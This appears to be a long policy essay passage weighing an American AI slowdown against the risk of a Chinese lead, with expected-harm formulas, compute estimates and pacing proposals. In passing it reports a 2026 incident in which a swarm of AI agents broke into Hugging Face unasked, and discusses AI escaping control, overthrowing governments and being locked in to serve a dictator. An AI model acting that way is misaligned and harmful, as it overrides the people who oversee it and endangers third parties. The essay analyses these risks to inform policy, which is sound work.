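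Caplan thought that succession was the key to making a regime last longer, because a dictator's heir may not share his beliefs. In another excerpt, on Econlib, he imagined a regime using genetic tests to keep natural sceptics out of the ruling party. AI offers a more direct method, since a ruler could put an AI system in charge of the army and the police and instruct it to pursue his goals after his death.

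Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined this possibility in a 2022 report, *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*. They concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, provided it was powerful enough to defend itself. Human institutions drift, partly because each generation reinterprets its instructions, but a computer can store a detailed record of somebody's goals, make many copies and compare them to correct errors.

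Rebellions and splits within the elite have also brought down dictators. AI could reduce both dangers by helping a ruler find plotters early and replace the soldiers and officials who might join them. Copies of one AI system would not compete with one another for power, but they would share any flaw. If a flaw made them disloyal, the ruler could lose his whole army rather than a single general.

Foreign countries have ended some of the worst regimes by force, including Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. They also weaken dictatorships by example. Caplan argued that a totalitarian state will fall dangerously behind its rivals unless its future leaders learn from abroad, but that what they learn undermines their faith in the system. North Korea has mostly chosen to fall behind. The Kim family has kept the country poor, but it has held power for three generations next to a much richer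 democracy. AI might free a regime from this dilemma if machines could do its research without any contact with foreigners. With a large enough lead, the regime could also conquer its rivals or forbid them to develop advanced technology.

Only that last step requires a lead over other countries. Surveillance, obedient weapons and an artificial successor could all work inside one country, and 80,000 Hours points out that a regime could buy, copy or steal them after somebody else invented them. An American lead would therefore do little to stop a Chinese dictatorship from making itself permanent at home. But it could protect people in other countries, along with the foreign competition that might still weaken the dictatorship.

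Using AI to make a dictatorship permanent, like using it for policing, requires the ruler to control the AI. A system that kept pursuing a dead ruler's goals for centuries, while running an army and meeting situations he never imagined, would have to be far more reliable than anything developers can build today. If nobody can build such a system, an attempt at lock-in will probably end in loss of control. People who think AI is very hard to control should therefore worry less about a permanent dictatorship than people who think it is easy.

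### How likely permanent rule is

Holden Karnofsky wrote a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century, partly because AI might lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he conceded that his discussion of this kind of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later wrote one, but its main conclusion is that AGI would make lock-in possible, which leaves open how likely lock-in is.

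80,000 Hours roughly estimates the chance of permanent authoritarian rule arising in the next century by multiplying three guesses. It gives a 25 per cent chance that technology makes such rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that somebody then tries to establish it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds, which comes to about 0.3 per cent. This covers attempts by anyone anywhere, including an American president or a company, so the part that depends on China leading in AI is smaller. But the estimate is very sensitive to the guesses. Raising them to 50, 50 and 20 per cent makes the result 5 per cent, which is 16 times as high.

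To be permanent, a regime would need a very low annual risk of falling. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling each year has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a century, but less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving for a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need to get the annual risk below 0.07 per cent. More efficient repression would not be enough to reduce the risk that far. AI would have to remove almost every way in which governments fall, including ways nobody has thought of.

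Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. In conditional estimates quoted by 80,000 Hours, he lowered the figure to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one country remains. He admitted that his estimates involved guesswork, but the 250-fold difference shows how much he relied on foreign competition to keep tyranny from lasting.

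Caplan's reasoning supports the fear of Chinese domination, since a country that conquered or controlled all the others would end competition between countries. It also applies to American domination and to a powerful world authority that enforces limits on AI. Caplan argued on Econlib (2008) that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government that later turned totalitarian. On his view, an agreement between two governments that remain rivals would be much less dangerous, because both countries would still exist.

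### How bad a future under the CCP would be

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that it matters much which country wins. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he considers two cases. In the first, AI is an ordinary transformative technology, like electricity or the car. Electricity made Thomas Edison rich, but it didn't give his descendants control of the world, and every developed country now has it. A country two years behind in AI would likewise have a slightly worse version and could catch up. In the second case, AI improves itself so fast that it produces thousands of years of progress in a few years, an event often called a singularity. A race could then have a real winner, but the developers would have no time to correct their mistakes, so safety would matter more than speed.

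Alexander thinks that today's political quarrels would lose most of their importance if humanity survived a singularity. He argues that Xi put Uyghurs in camps for fear of a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a government with the power a singularity would give it. He also expects enough wealth that the ruler could satisfy everyone at almost no cost. His main condition is that the ruler is not a sadist, and he thinks that Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all meet it. He would not accept a lower chance of human survival to replace one of them with another.

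He admits this condition is "doing a lot of work", and it may not be strong enough. A ruler who takes no pleasure in cruelty can still regard a religion as a disease or a minority language as a threat to national unity, and abundance gives him no reason to change his mind. Few dictatorships have loosened their control simply because they felt secure.

Alexander's two cases also leave out the possibility, which now looks realistic, that AI speeds up its own development over months or years instead of a single night. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. If this continues over months or years, developers would have some time to correct their mistakes, and a lead of a few months could still grow into a large difference in ability, so someone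 could win the race and stay in control of their AI.

A less hopeful view than Alexander's is that most people might live fairly well under a permanent CCP government, but humanity would lose most of what it could have achieved. A secure government might police everyday speech less, and AI could help it avoid economic disasters such as the Great Leap Forward, which led to a famine that killed tens of millions of Chinese people around 1960. But moral progress has often started with unpopular minorities, such as the early campaigners against slavery. A government that could permanently silence such minorities might preserve today's moral mistakes, including some that nobody has noticed yet. The objection is to the system of government, not to Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and is a democracy.

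How bad CCP rule would be relative to human extinction depends partly on the future we compare them with. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 points, a future under the CCP 10 and extinction 0. Compared with the best future, CCP rule loses 90 points and extinction loses 100, so the two look almost equally bad. But an American-led future would have faults too. If it were worth only 20 points, CCP rule would lose 10 and extinction 20, so CCP rule would be half as bad as extinction. Someone who cares only about people alive today might say it is much less than half as bad, because a comfortable life under a dictatorship is far better than death. 80,000 Hours takes a darker view of life under permanent totalitarian rule and considers it as bad as extinction or worse.

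### What loss of control would cost, and what time could buy

The harm from a loss of control could also vary widely. Amodei's concern grew after an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked to. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet's equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Countries could recover from that, but not from AI systems overthrowing every government, which Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects if development continues at full speed.

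Slowing down helps only if researchers can use the time to make AI safer. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to show the behaviour that worries him. Current models are much more informative, and he believes one or two extra years of safety work could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He gives no figure for the reduction, and researchers might spend the extra time on methods that fail on the next generation of models.

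### The comparison as a formula

These judgements fit into a simple calculation. Let r be the chance that a democracy leads in AI and then loses control of it, and let C be the harm that this would do. Let q be the chance that an authoritarian state leads, and A the average harm from such a lead. Both harms are relative to a future in which a democracy leads and keeps control. The expected harm, which is each harm multiplied by its chance and then added up, is:

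r × C + q × A

Slowing reduces r by some amount, Δr, and increases q by some amount, Δq. It therefore prevents an expected harm of Δr × C and adds one of Δq × A. Slowing is better when:

Δr × C > Δq × A

Suppose that a slowdown cuts the chance of losing control by 3 percentage points and raises the chance of an authoritarian lead by 10 points. Slowing is better only if loss of control is more than 3.3 times as bad as an authoritarian lead. If the slowdown raises the chance of an authoritarian lead by only 1 point, slowing is better if loss of control is more than a third as bad. The table gives this threshold for different effects of slowing.

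| Rise in the chance of an authoritarian lead | Loss of control becomes 1 point less likely | 3 points less likely | 10 points less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 3 points | 3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 points | 10 | 3.3 | 1 |

People can easily overvalue A by imagining the worst case. A is an average over everything an authoritarian lead could mean, from a few years of better Chinese drones to permanent control of the world. If one such lead in ten ended in permanent control as bad as loss of control, and the other nine did little harm, A would be about a tenth of C. Slowing would then be clearly better in the example with 3 points and 10 points, because 3 is more than a tenth of 10. To reach the opposite conclusion, supporters of the rivalry argument have to show that a lead would often turn into domination, or that even a temporary lead would be very harmful.

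### When the rival has the accident

Supporters can increase A in another way, which Amodei uses when he says that Chinese projects would run the risk of losing control themselves. A Chinese accident could harm the whole world as much as an American one. If p is the chance that a leading authoritarian state loses control of its AI, and T is the harm when it leads and keeps control, then:

A = p × C + (1 − p) × T

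Suppose that a Chinese lead under full control would be a quarter as bad as loss of control. If China had no chance of losing control, A would be 0.25 × C. With Δr at 3 points and Δq at 10, slowing would be slightly better, because 3 is more than 10 × 0.25, or 2.5. If China had a 20 per cent chance of losing control, A would rise to 0.4 × C, and slowing would be worse, because 3 is less than 10 × 0.4, or 4. China's chance of losing control can therefore reverse the answer, even for people without strong views on the CCP's politics.

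Amodei considers both the possibility that China loses control of AI and the possibility that it keeps control and dominates other countries. Bauschard is therefore unfair to say that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control and then assuming that it would obey Beijing. Amodei's argument is weaker where he claims that American companies are carefully preventing the risks that Chinese projects would run. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an American company, and Amodei himself writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

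The value of p also depends on how China came to lead. The United States is ahead now, so a Chinese lead would probably be narrow at first. Both countries would then have reason to hurry and little time for safety work. A country with a larger lead could take more time for safety work, although it might use the lead for something else.

### A race that no country wins

Tegmark goes further and argues that no country can win. His 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars* attacks Amodei's "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

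Tegmark replies that the plan confuses an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, with a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either reaches the finish line. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. Machines would then end up in charge of both the United States and China, whichever country won.

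On Tegmark's view, p is close to 1, so A is about equal to C. If nobody can control AGI, an American slowdown that hands the lead to China only replaces an American catastrophe with a Chinese one. The fall in r equals the rise in q, and the world gains nothing except some delay. Tegmark's argument is therefore a strong case against racing, but it gives little support to the United States slowing down alone unless the delay gives researchers time to solve the control problem or leads China to stop as well.

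He proposes that each country restrict uncontrollable AI for its own protection. The United States and China already require safety tests for medicines and aircraft for their own benefit, and he wants similar standards for AI. Companies could sell any "tool AI" that people can control, but before building AGI they would have to show, with numbers, that it was safe. If Chinese leaders believed that AGI would overthrow them, they would have no reason to build it first. They may not believe this, though, and a government that thinks it can control AGI will see another country's restraint as an opportunity.

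Tegmark thinks people would lose little by waiting, because tool AI could deliver most of the benefits they want, including new medicines. Amodei worries more about delay. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. The formula leaves out the harm from delaying such benefits. Including it would add a reason not to slow down that has nothing to do with China.

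### Same values, different estimates

Many people who argue about slowing AI probably largely agree on whether tyranny is worse than extinction but disagree about how likely each is, even though their arguments often sound like they are about which is worse. A commenter on Tegmark's essay suspected that people who are very worried about AI tend to consider loss of control likely and eternal authoritarianism unlikely, and that Amodei believes the reverse. The commenter was only guessing about Amodei, but such a difference would be enough to explain why two people who dread both outcomes support opposite policies.

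People who disagree about slowing down often disagree about Δq, the amount by which a slowdown would raise the chance of an authoritarian lead. Suppose two officials think that an authoritarian lead and loss of control would be equally bad, and that a six-month slowdown would make loss of control 3 percentage points less likely. One thinks the United States is well over a year ahead, so the slowdown would make a Chinese lead only 1 point more likely. The other thinks China is a few months behind and would overtake the United States, and puts the increase at 10 points. The first should support the slowdown and the second should oppose it. Neither could persuade the other by describing the camps in Xinjiang or a machine takeover, because they already agree on how bad each outcome would be.

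Amodei's position also depends on Δq. As Bauschard summarises it, democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects. Δq would be close to zero for a short slowdown, then rise steeply once the lead ran out. Someone who shares Amodei's values could therefore reject his proposal only because they think the lead is shorter than he does.

Values can still decide the answer when the estimates put the two sides of the formula close together, because it then matters whether someone thinks an authoritarian future would be a tenth as bad as extinction or nearly as bad. Someone who considers loss of control science fiction will set Δr at zero and oppose any slowdown that carries even a small risk of a Chinese lead, no matter how far ahead the US is.

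## How much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing

The fourth claim of the rivalry argument is that the United States would lose its lead by slowing. The size of that lead matters to anyone who fears both an authoritarian lead and loss of control, and it depends on the measure used. By recent estimates, the United States has roughly six to ten times as much compute as China, but its best models are less than a year ahead. China may already be ahead in using AI in factories.

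### Measuring the lead

Analysts usually measure the lead in model ability by counting the months between an American model first reaching a certain score on a test and a Chinese model matching it. In November 2026, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put the gap at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the same range that Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra has given. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) put American models "at least several months" ahead.

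These figures describe only models that outsiders can test. Companies on both sides use models internally before they release them, so the true gap could be wider or narrower. Test scores can also overstate the ability of a model that its developer has trained to do well on familiar tests.

To measure the lead in compute, analysts estimate how many AI chips each country has, multiply by how much calculation each type of chip can do, and add up the results. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 per cent of compute capacity and China 12 per cent, a ratio of a little over six to one. Wang's figure is roughly seven to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for Forethought, uses nine to one. The figures probably differ partly because smuggled chips are hard to count and Chinese companies can rent American chips in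 third countries.

The ratio could widen, because China makes few advanced chips itself. An analysis that Anthropic cites expects Huawei to produce 4 per cent as much compute as the American chip company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. American companies also plan to spend much more. Chan told Congress in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest a little over $53 billion over three years.

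Adoption has no equivalent single measure. Countries could rank differently depending on whether one counts the firms that use AI, the robots in factories or the exchanges chatbots handle. JPMorganChase describes the American government's strategy as focused on the most capable models and the Chinese government's as increasingly focused on deployment. China also has the larger manufacturing base, which matters for drones and robots. A slowdown at the frontier would not directly affect any of this, since American companies and agencies could keep adopting existing models.

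### Why a large lead in compute gives a short lead in models

A ninefold advantage in compute does not guarantee models that are years ahead, partly because even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, as RAND points out. A Chinese company can therefore gather enough chips for one competitive training run, but it then has fewer left for trying other approaches or serving customers. The shortage limits the amount of AI China can run more than the quality of its best model.

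Copying is another reason the American lead is shorter than the country's advantage in compute would suggest. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated in November 2025 that a tenfold advantage in compute was worth about one to two years of progress. Current estimates put the lead at six to nine months. Anthropic says two workarounds have allowed Chinese companies to stay close despite export controls.

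The first workaround is to get American chips anyway. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in data centres in South-East Asia. Export law does not prevent this, because it covers the sale of chips but not their use over the internet.

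The other workaround is distillation. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies create thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its access rules and collect the answers of American models in bulk. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that by July, Anthropic was saying its Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap this way. Anthropic has an interest in stopping the practice because it sells the models, but OpenAI and Google have condemned it too.

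Distillation has limits. A company can distil only a model it can reach, so an unreleased model is much safer than a public one. The company also needs a fair amount of compute to train on the answers it collects, and copying them brings it close to the leader but not ahead. Theft would be more serious, because someone who steals a model's parameters gets all its abilities at once, including any its developer has not released. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can make up most of it overnight, and argues that American companies are not on course to protect their models from a hostile state.

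If Chinese companies copied every American advance seven months after it appeared, American companies could double their speed and still be seven months ahead. They would make more progress in those seven months, so the gap in ability would grow, but China would also get better models sooner. To lengthen its lead in time, the United States would have to slow the copying through better security, tighter access or fewer releases.

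Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If so, the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing. *America First* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about open models from outside the United States, though it relies on one researcher's rough estimate.

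How much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing depends on how much of China's progress is its own. If most of it comes from American models, China would slow down soon after the United States did. But Chinese companies also have very talented researchers, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a long American pause would give them time to copy everything available and then continue on their own.

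### The lead Anthropic wants by 2028

Anthropic's May paper treats the rivalry as a contest on four fronts. Anthropic considers the most important to be "intelligence", which means having the most capable models. The others are adoption at home, distribution abroad and "resilience", the ability to keep a country politically stable while AI transforms its economy. The paper warns that China could make up for slightly worse models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply.

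It then describes two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has closed the gaps in its export controls and stopped most distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China does not match that year's new American models until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI, and their lead attracts more allies and customers. In the other version, Washington has left the gaps open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the Chinese military uses them for cyber-attacks. Data centres built by Huawei and Alibaba serve much of the world's poorer half with models that are cheap and good enough.

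To reach the better version, Anthropic asks the government to crack down on smuggling, on the use of foreign data centres and on sales of chipmaking equipment. It asks Congress to make clear that distilling a company's models without permission is illegal, and to help American companies share information about distillation attempts. It also supports the Trump administration's efforts to sell American AI abroad.

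The case for export controls depends on the claim that ingenuity cannot easily replace compute. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. As AI takes over more of the research, chips also determine how many AI systems a company can use for it. Anthropic cites an estimate that if the United States tightened its export restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

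Critics answer that controls push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already investing heavily in chips years before the controls began, and that Chinese manufacturers still cannot make the most advanced ones in quantity. It also quotes Chinese executives who say a shortage of chips is holding them back. They would probably say this anyway if they wanted to buy American chips, but their complaints fit the production figures.

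The paper supports its claim that the gaps exist much better than its claim about what closing them would achieve. It gives plausible reasons to hope that the American lead would grow from several months to 12 or 24, but it doesn't estimate how many months smuggling or distillation takes off that lead. It also gives no probability for either of its 2028 scenarios.

Anthropic wanted a long lead partly for safety reasons. It argued that if Chinese companies are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to skip tests and governments will hesitate to require them. It also said that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for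 American models.

### Amodei's limit on slowing down

In May, Anthropic wanted a longer lead in model ability and did not propose giving any of it up. Amodei proposed giving up some of the lead in September, after AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. His essay that month sets out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Banks already work alongside embedded supervisors in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for its competitors.
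2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking whether they comply.

The first two steps do not require China to do anything, so Amodei needs a way to decide how far democracies can slow down by themselves. The rule that Bauschard reports, that they can slow only by as much as they lead, is meant to provide one.

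Under the rule, how long the lead lasts depends on how much the United States slows down. A complete pause loses one month of lead every month, so a lead of six to nine months would be gone within nine months if China kept moving at the same pace. If American companies instead advanced at three-quarters of China's pace, they would lose three months of lead a year, and the same lead would last two to three years. Slowing down therefore gives researchers far more time than pausing does, though the models they study would keep improving.

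The current US lead is less than a year, which is too short for the extra year or two of safety work that Amodei wants. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped to secure by 2028 would cover it almost exactly. This explains why he asks for both a slowdown and tighter export controls. His requests on export controls, which Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), largely repeat those in Anthropic's May paper.

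However, new controls take time to affect a rival's supply of chips, and Amodei worries about what AI could do within 6 to 12 months. If the controls widen the US lead only in 2028, they can't offset a slowdown in 2027.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also create a general power to pace the frontier and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Under the speed limit, a company that developed a much more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that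 the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and listed three export-control bills that Amodei supports: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

### How a slower American effort could keep up

Amodei measures the American lead in months of model ability. Parrack thinks this is the wrong lead to measure, because compute is the more important American advantage. He uses "pacing" to mean limiting how much compute companies use for frontier research, for example with a cap, while they continue to sell and use their existing models. He assumes the safety case for pacing holds and asks only whether the United States can pace without losing too much of its lead.

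Parrack starts by comparing individual companies. A leading American lab has perhaps 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. This is much less than the national ratio of nine, because American compute is divided among more companies. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, because some experiments must wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times the compute does research about 1.9 times as fast when both labs have equally capable AI.

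This is close to a square-root rule, under which a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. With 3.5 times the Chinese lab's compute, the American lab would work about 1.87 times as fast. It could match the Chinese lab's speed with 29 per cent of its compute (1 ÷ 3.5). If it used 57 per cent, twice as much as the Chinese lab, it would still work about 1.4 times as fast and could use the rest for safety, security and customers.

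However, the calculation assumes that the two labs learn only from their own research. A lab that can copy does not need to discover everything itself. Let b be the factor by which copying speeds up the Chinese lab, so that b is 1 if copying gives it no help. Under the square-root rule, the share of its research compute that the American lab needs in order to keep pace is:

share = b² ÷ 3.5

| Effect of copying on the Chinese lab's speed | Share of research compute the American lab needs to keep pace |
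|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| 1.2 times as fast | 41% |
| 1.5 times as fast | 64% |
| Twice as fast | 114% |

In the last row, the American lab falls behind even at full speed. Chinese companies have stayed within a year of the frontier with a fraction of the compute, so copying probably helps them a good deal. Parrack's figure of 29 per cent is therefore likely to be too optimistic. Better security would move the United States up the table. Slowing down would too, up to a point, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. Parrack argues that pacing would allow time to secure American labs against spies.

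He also suggests that pacing might not slow a company down overall, because a steadier pace could avoid setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has had to notify more than 100 organisations about its agents' misbehaviour. That is possible, but a company that slows down is certain to give up time and may not make it up by avoiding setbacks.

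Parrack's argument about deployment is the part of his case that depends least on research speed. Even if Chinese models became as good as American ones, the United States could run about nine times as many copies, as workers, soldiers' assistants or defenders against cyber-attacks. He adds that if China put half its compute into research and the United States spent the same amount, about 17 times as much compute would be left for American use as for Chinese use. That figure assumes a single American effort, but it would still be 14 if four companies each matched the whole Chinese effort. Extra copies would help less where factories are the bottleneck, though, and a cyber-attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defenders missed.

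Parrack considers three ways the advantage could fail. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If the largest American lab had a fifth of the country's compute, the nine-to-one ratio would give it 1.8 times as much as all of China, so pooling would not be enough for China to catch up. If the lab had only a tenth, a fully pooled Chinese effort would have slightly more compute than the lab. To pool its compute, China would have to take chips away from its own customers and factories, but a government that thought the race was nearly over might be willing. The United States could respond by letting its companies work together, which is one of the changes Amodei says would need government support.

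Export controls might also fail while the United States was slowing down. Alexander, using figures from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Allowing Nvidia to sell China its advanced chips would cut this to about twice as much. If the national ratio fell from nine to two and the gap between labs shrank in proportion, the leading American lab would have about 0.8 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, leaving it no room to slow down.

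The controls may not hold. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* said that American policy in December 2026 could go towards either trading the controls away in deals with China or enforcing them firmly, but that something in between was more likely. A politician who opposes safety rules because of China but supports selling it chips is giving up far more of the lead than the United States would lose through the rules.

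Parrack still worries that the United States might lose its lead by accident, but under his own estimate a small mistake would be easy to correct. If American companies found that they were three months behind and returned to full speed, they would advance 1.9 months for every month of Chinese progress and catch up in a little over three months. They would first have to notice that they were behind, which could be difficult if China kept its better model secret.

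### What different measures would cost

Measures that people describe as slowing AI vary in cost by a factor of a hundred or more. Alexander considered some of the least expensive, laws such as California's SB 53, which require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run similar tests, at about $5 million and $15 million. Allowing for higher salaries, he guessed that a company would spend $25 million, or about a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI labs told him that staff time and delay would make the cost ten times higher, or 1 per cent of the cost of the run. He added another 1 per cent for rules that might come next, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips.

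On these figures, a tenfold advantage in compute becomes about 9.8-fold. Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, so a 2 per cent rise in the cost of training would shorten the US lead by about three to six days. Even if he is wrong by a factor of ten, the loss is one or two months. He also thinks these rules could lengthen the lead, because they push companies to protect their models from theft and would make smuggled chips easier to find.

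The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much larger slowdown, has modelled several stronger measures that Alexander's estimate does not cover, including waiting periods and caps on research compute. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how far waiting periods would delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of limiting the share of compute that companies spend on making models more capable.

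| Measure | Estimated delay to American AI |
|---|---|
| Disclosure and testing rules | 3 to 6 days |
| Six-week delay to one large training run, while other research continues | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period before using a new model for AI research | 2 to 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 2 to 5 months |
| 15 per cent cap on compute for improving models | About a year |
| Full pause | As long as the pause lasts |

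The delays in the table are rough estimates. Those for waiting periods are the middle of a wide range, and assume that companies apply the wait to every improvement for as long as AI is accelerating. The delays are also relative to the progress the United States would otherwise have made, so it would lose less of its lead over China if China slowed down too.

Even so, a measure's name is a poor guide to how much of the lead it would use up. A six-week delay to a training run sets the company back only days, because its researchers can keep improving their methods and make up most of the time. The first three measures in the table would use up no more than about a month of a six-to-nine-month lead, so a politician who says that any slowdown would hand the lead to China is wrong about them. The longer waiting period would use up a large part of the lead.

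A cap is harder to judge. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on making models more capable. Capping that share at 15 per cent would cut its research compute by more than three quarters. If the company had started with 3.5 times as much research compute as its Chinese counterpart, it would then have about 0.8 times as much and would slowly fall behind. A cap of about 18 per cent would leave the two level, provided that China gained nothing from copying. So Parrack's argument supports a cap, but a looser one than Larsen and Dean's unless China slows down as well.

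A cap would also be hard to enforce. Larsen and Dean want companies to log every job that runs on their chips, sort the jobs by whether they improve a model's abilities, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. They admit that some cases are hard to classify, because a better method for making models reason clearly, for example, could help both safety and ability. Lifland and his colleagues suggested minimums instead, such as 70 per cent of compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that the company has to publish, so that the company would gain little by passing off ordinary research as safety work.

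Of the measures listed, only a full unilateral pause clearly fits the fear behind claim four. A pause of more than nine months would exceed the American lead unless China depended heavily on American models. Lifland nevertheless wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, use the time to seek an agreement with China, and resume if Beijing is determined to race. He doubts that one or two years of safety work would be enough, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing. The American lead is much shorter than that, so on his view no slowdown by the United States alone could make the risk very small, however the country used its lead.

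### Whether a lost lead could be recovered

These calculations assume that the United States could regain a lost lead by speeding up again. The best reason to reject them is that AI may soon improve itself too quickly for the United States to catch up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this case in 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, and that authoritarian states could use it to conquer the world.

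When AI does most AI research, the country with the better AI makes faster progress, so a small lead grows. If China got ahead during this period, American companies could return to full speed and still fall further behind each month, because China's AI would be better at research. They might lose any chance of catching up if China then used its AI to disable American data centres.

Parrack estimates that the American lab is 1.9 times as fast as the Chinese one when both have equally capable AI. To outweigh that advantage, China's AI would have to be more than 1.9 times as useful for research as America's. If China were three months ahead and the usefulness of AI for research doubled every year, China's AI would be only 1.2 times as useful, and the United States would catch up. If usefulness doubled every three months, China's AI would be twice as useful, and America's compute would not be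 enough to overcome a three-month lead.

So the argument depends on how fast AI is improving AI research, and on how much of that speed comes from the models rather than the chips that run them. Amodei gives no doubling time for the recent acceleration. The calculation also leaves out copying, which would help the United States if it had fallen behind. It could try to distil Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, although Anthropic says Chinese companies have started to keep their best ones private.

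Anyone convinced by the argument has a reason to choose measures that the government can quickly reverse. Under a cap on research, companies keep their chips and use them to serve customers, so they could move the chips back to research soon after learning of a Chinese breakthrough. A slowdown that stopped companies from building data centres would take years to undo. Aschenbrenner himself wanted some of a lead to be used for safety rather than speed. He wrote that every month of it would matter for safety too, because the greatest danger is a tight race in which both sides feel they have to abandon caution.

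The effect of a slowdown also depends on its timing. Before AI can do most of the research, a delay of a few months gives up relatively little capability, but researchers can learn less about safety because the models are less dangerous. Safety work on the newest models would be more valuable later, when each month of delay would also lose much more of the lead. Amodei wants to slow down now because he thinks the shift to AI doing most of the research has begun but is not complete.

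Slowing for too long is risky because the American advantage in compute may not last. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecast that the crucial period would come in 2027 and 2028, when China's main chip manufacturer would still be trying to catch up. Alexander expects China to solve its chip shortage in the 2030s. A slowdown of a year or two would still leave the United States with far more compute when AI starts to automate its own development, but a slowdown of ten years might not, even if American companies kept their lead in models.

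## How each side's fear affects the other, and what a joint slowdown requires

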